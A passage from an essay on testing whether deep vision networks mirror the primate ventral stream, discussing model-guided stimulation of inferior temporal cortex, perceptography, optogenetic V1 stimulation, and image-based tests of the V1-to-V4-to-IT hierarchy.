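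Neither experiment produced both results, so the evidence that the model can guide stimulation is preliminary. Mehrer and colleagues also say they still need to test whether randomly chosen electrodes and images would work as well. Without that comparison, the shift in the second experiment shows that stimulating IT can change choices, but not that the model was needed to choose where to stimulate.

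They also simulated what an animal might see during stimulation. When they stimulated face-selective units in the network and turned the result back into a picture, a second face appeared on a cat and a bear's face grew larger. This resembles a report from a patient who saw faces on objects when doctors stimulated a face-selective area. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* describes a method for producing images of what monkeys experience when light activates about a cubic millimeter of IT. Researchers could compare these images with a network's predictions for the same site.

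All of these studies concern the last stage of the ventral stream, IT, and its effect on behavior. Schrimpf and colleagues state that their approach assumes a direct correspondence between the stages of the network and the ventral stream. Even a perfect prediction of how IT stimulation changes a monkey's choices would not test whether earlier layers correspond to V1, V2 and V4.

### Changing one stage and measuring the next

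Experiments on the brain alone already use the right design for testing a hierarchy. In *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity in the visual association cortex*, Ortiz-Rios, Agayby and Schmid activated V1 with light and measured the effect on higher areas. To test whether a network shares these stages, researchers could activate the matching units in its early layer and predict which sites in V2 or V4 should respond, and how strongly. They should also repeat the prediction with the layers matched to the wrong areas. If the wrong order predicted the effect equally well, the result would not support an ordered correspondence between layers and areas.

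Such a test would be difficult. Artificial stimulation may produce patterns of activity that no image produces, and a network trained on photographs may respond to them unpredictably. V2 and V4 also send signals back to V1, so the effect of changing V1 soon mixes with feedback. Recording only the first few milliseconds of the response would reduce this problem.

Images are a less invasive way to change brain activity. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* suggests using model-designed images to tightly control activity in one brain area while measuring the effect on a related one. For example, researchers might find pairs of images that evoke different activity in V1 but the same activity in V4. If IT receives all its visual information through V4, both images in a pair should also evoke the same activity in IT. If they don't, some information reaches IT by another route,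 and a network that passes everything through a single V4-like layer has the wrong structure.

Laboratories have much of the necessary equipment. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* describes experiments on macaques with electrodes in V1, V4 and posterior IT, in which the firing of a chosen neuron guided the generation of new images from one block of trials to the next. Finding two images that evoke the same activity across a whole area is much harder than driving one neuron, because electrodes sample only a small fraction of V4. Two images that evoke the same responses in the recorded neurons may evoke different responses in the others, and researchers could then mistake a signal they missed in V4 for one that bypassed it.
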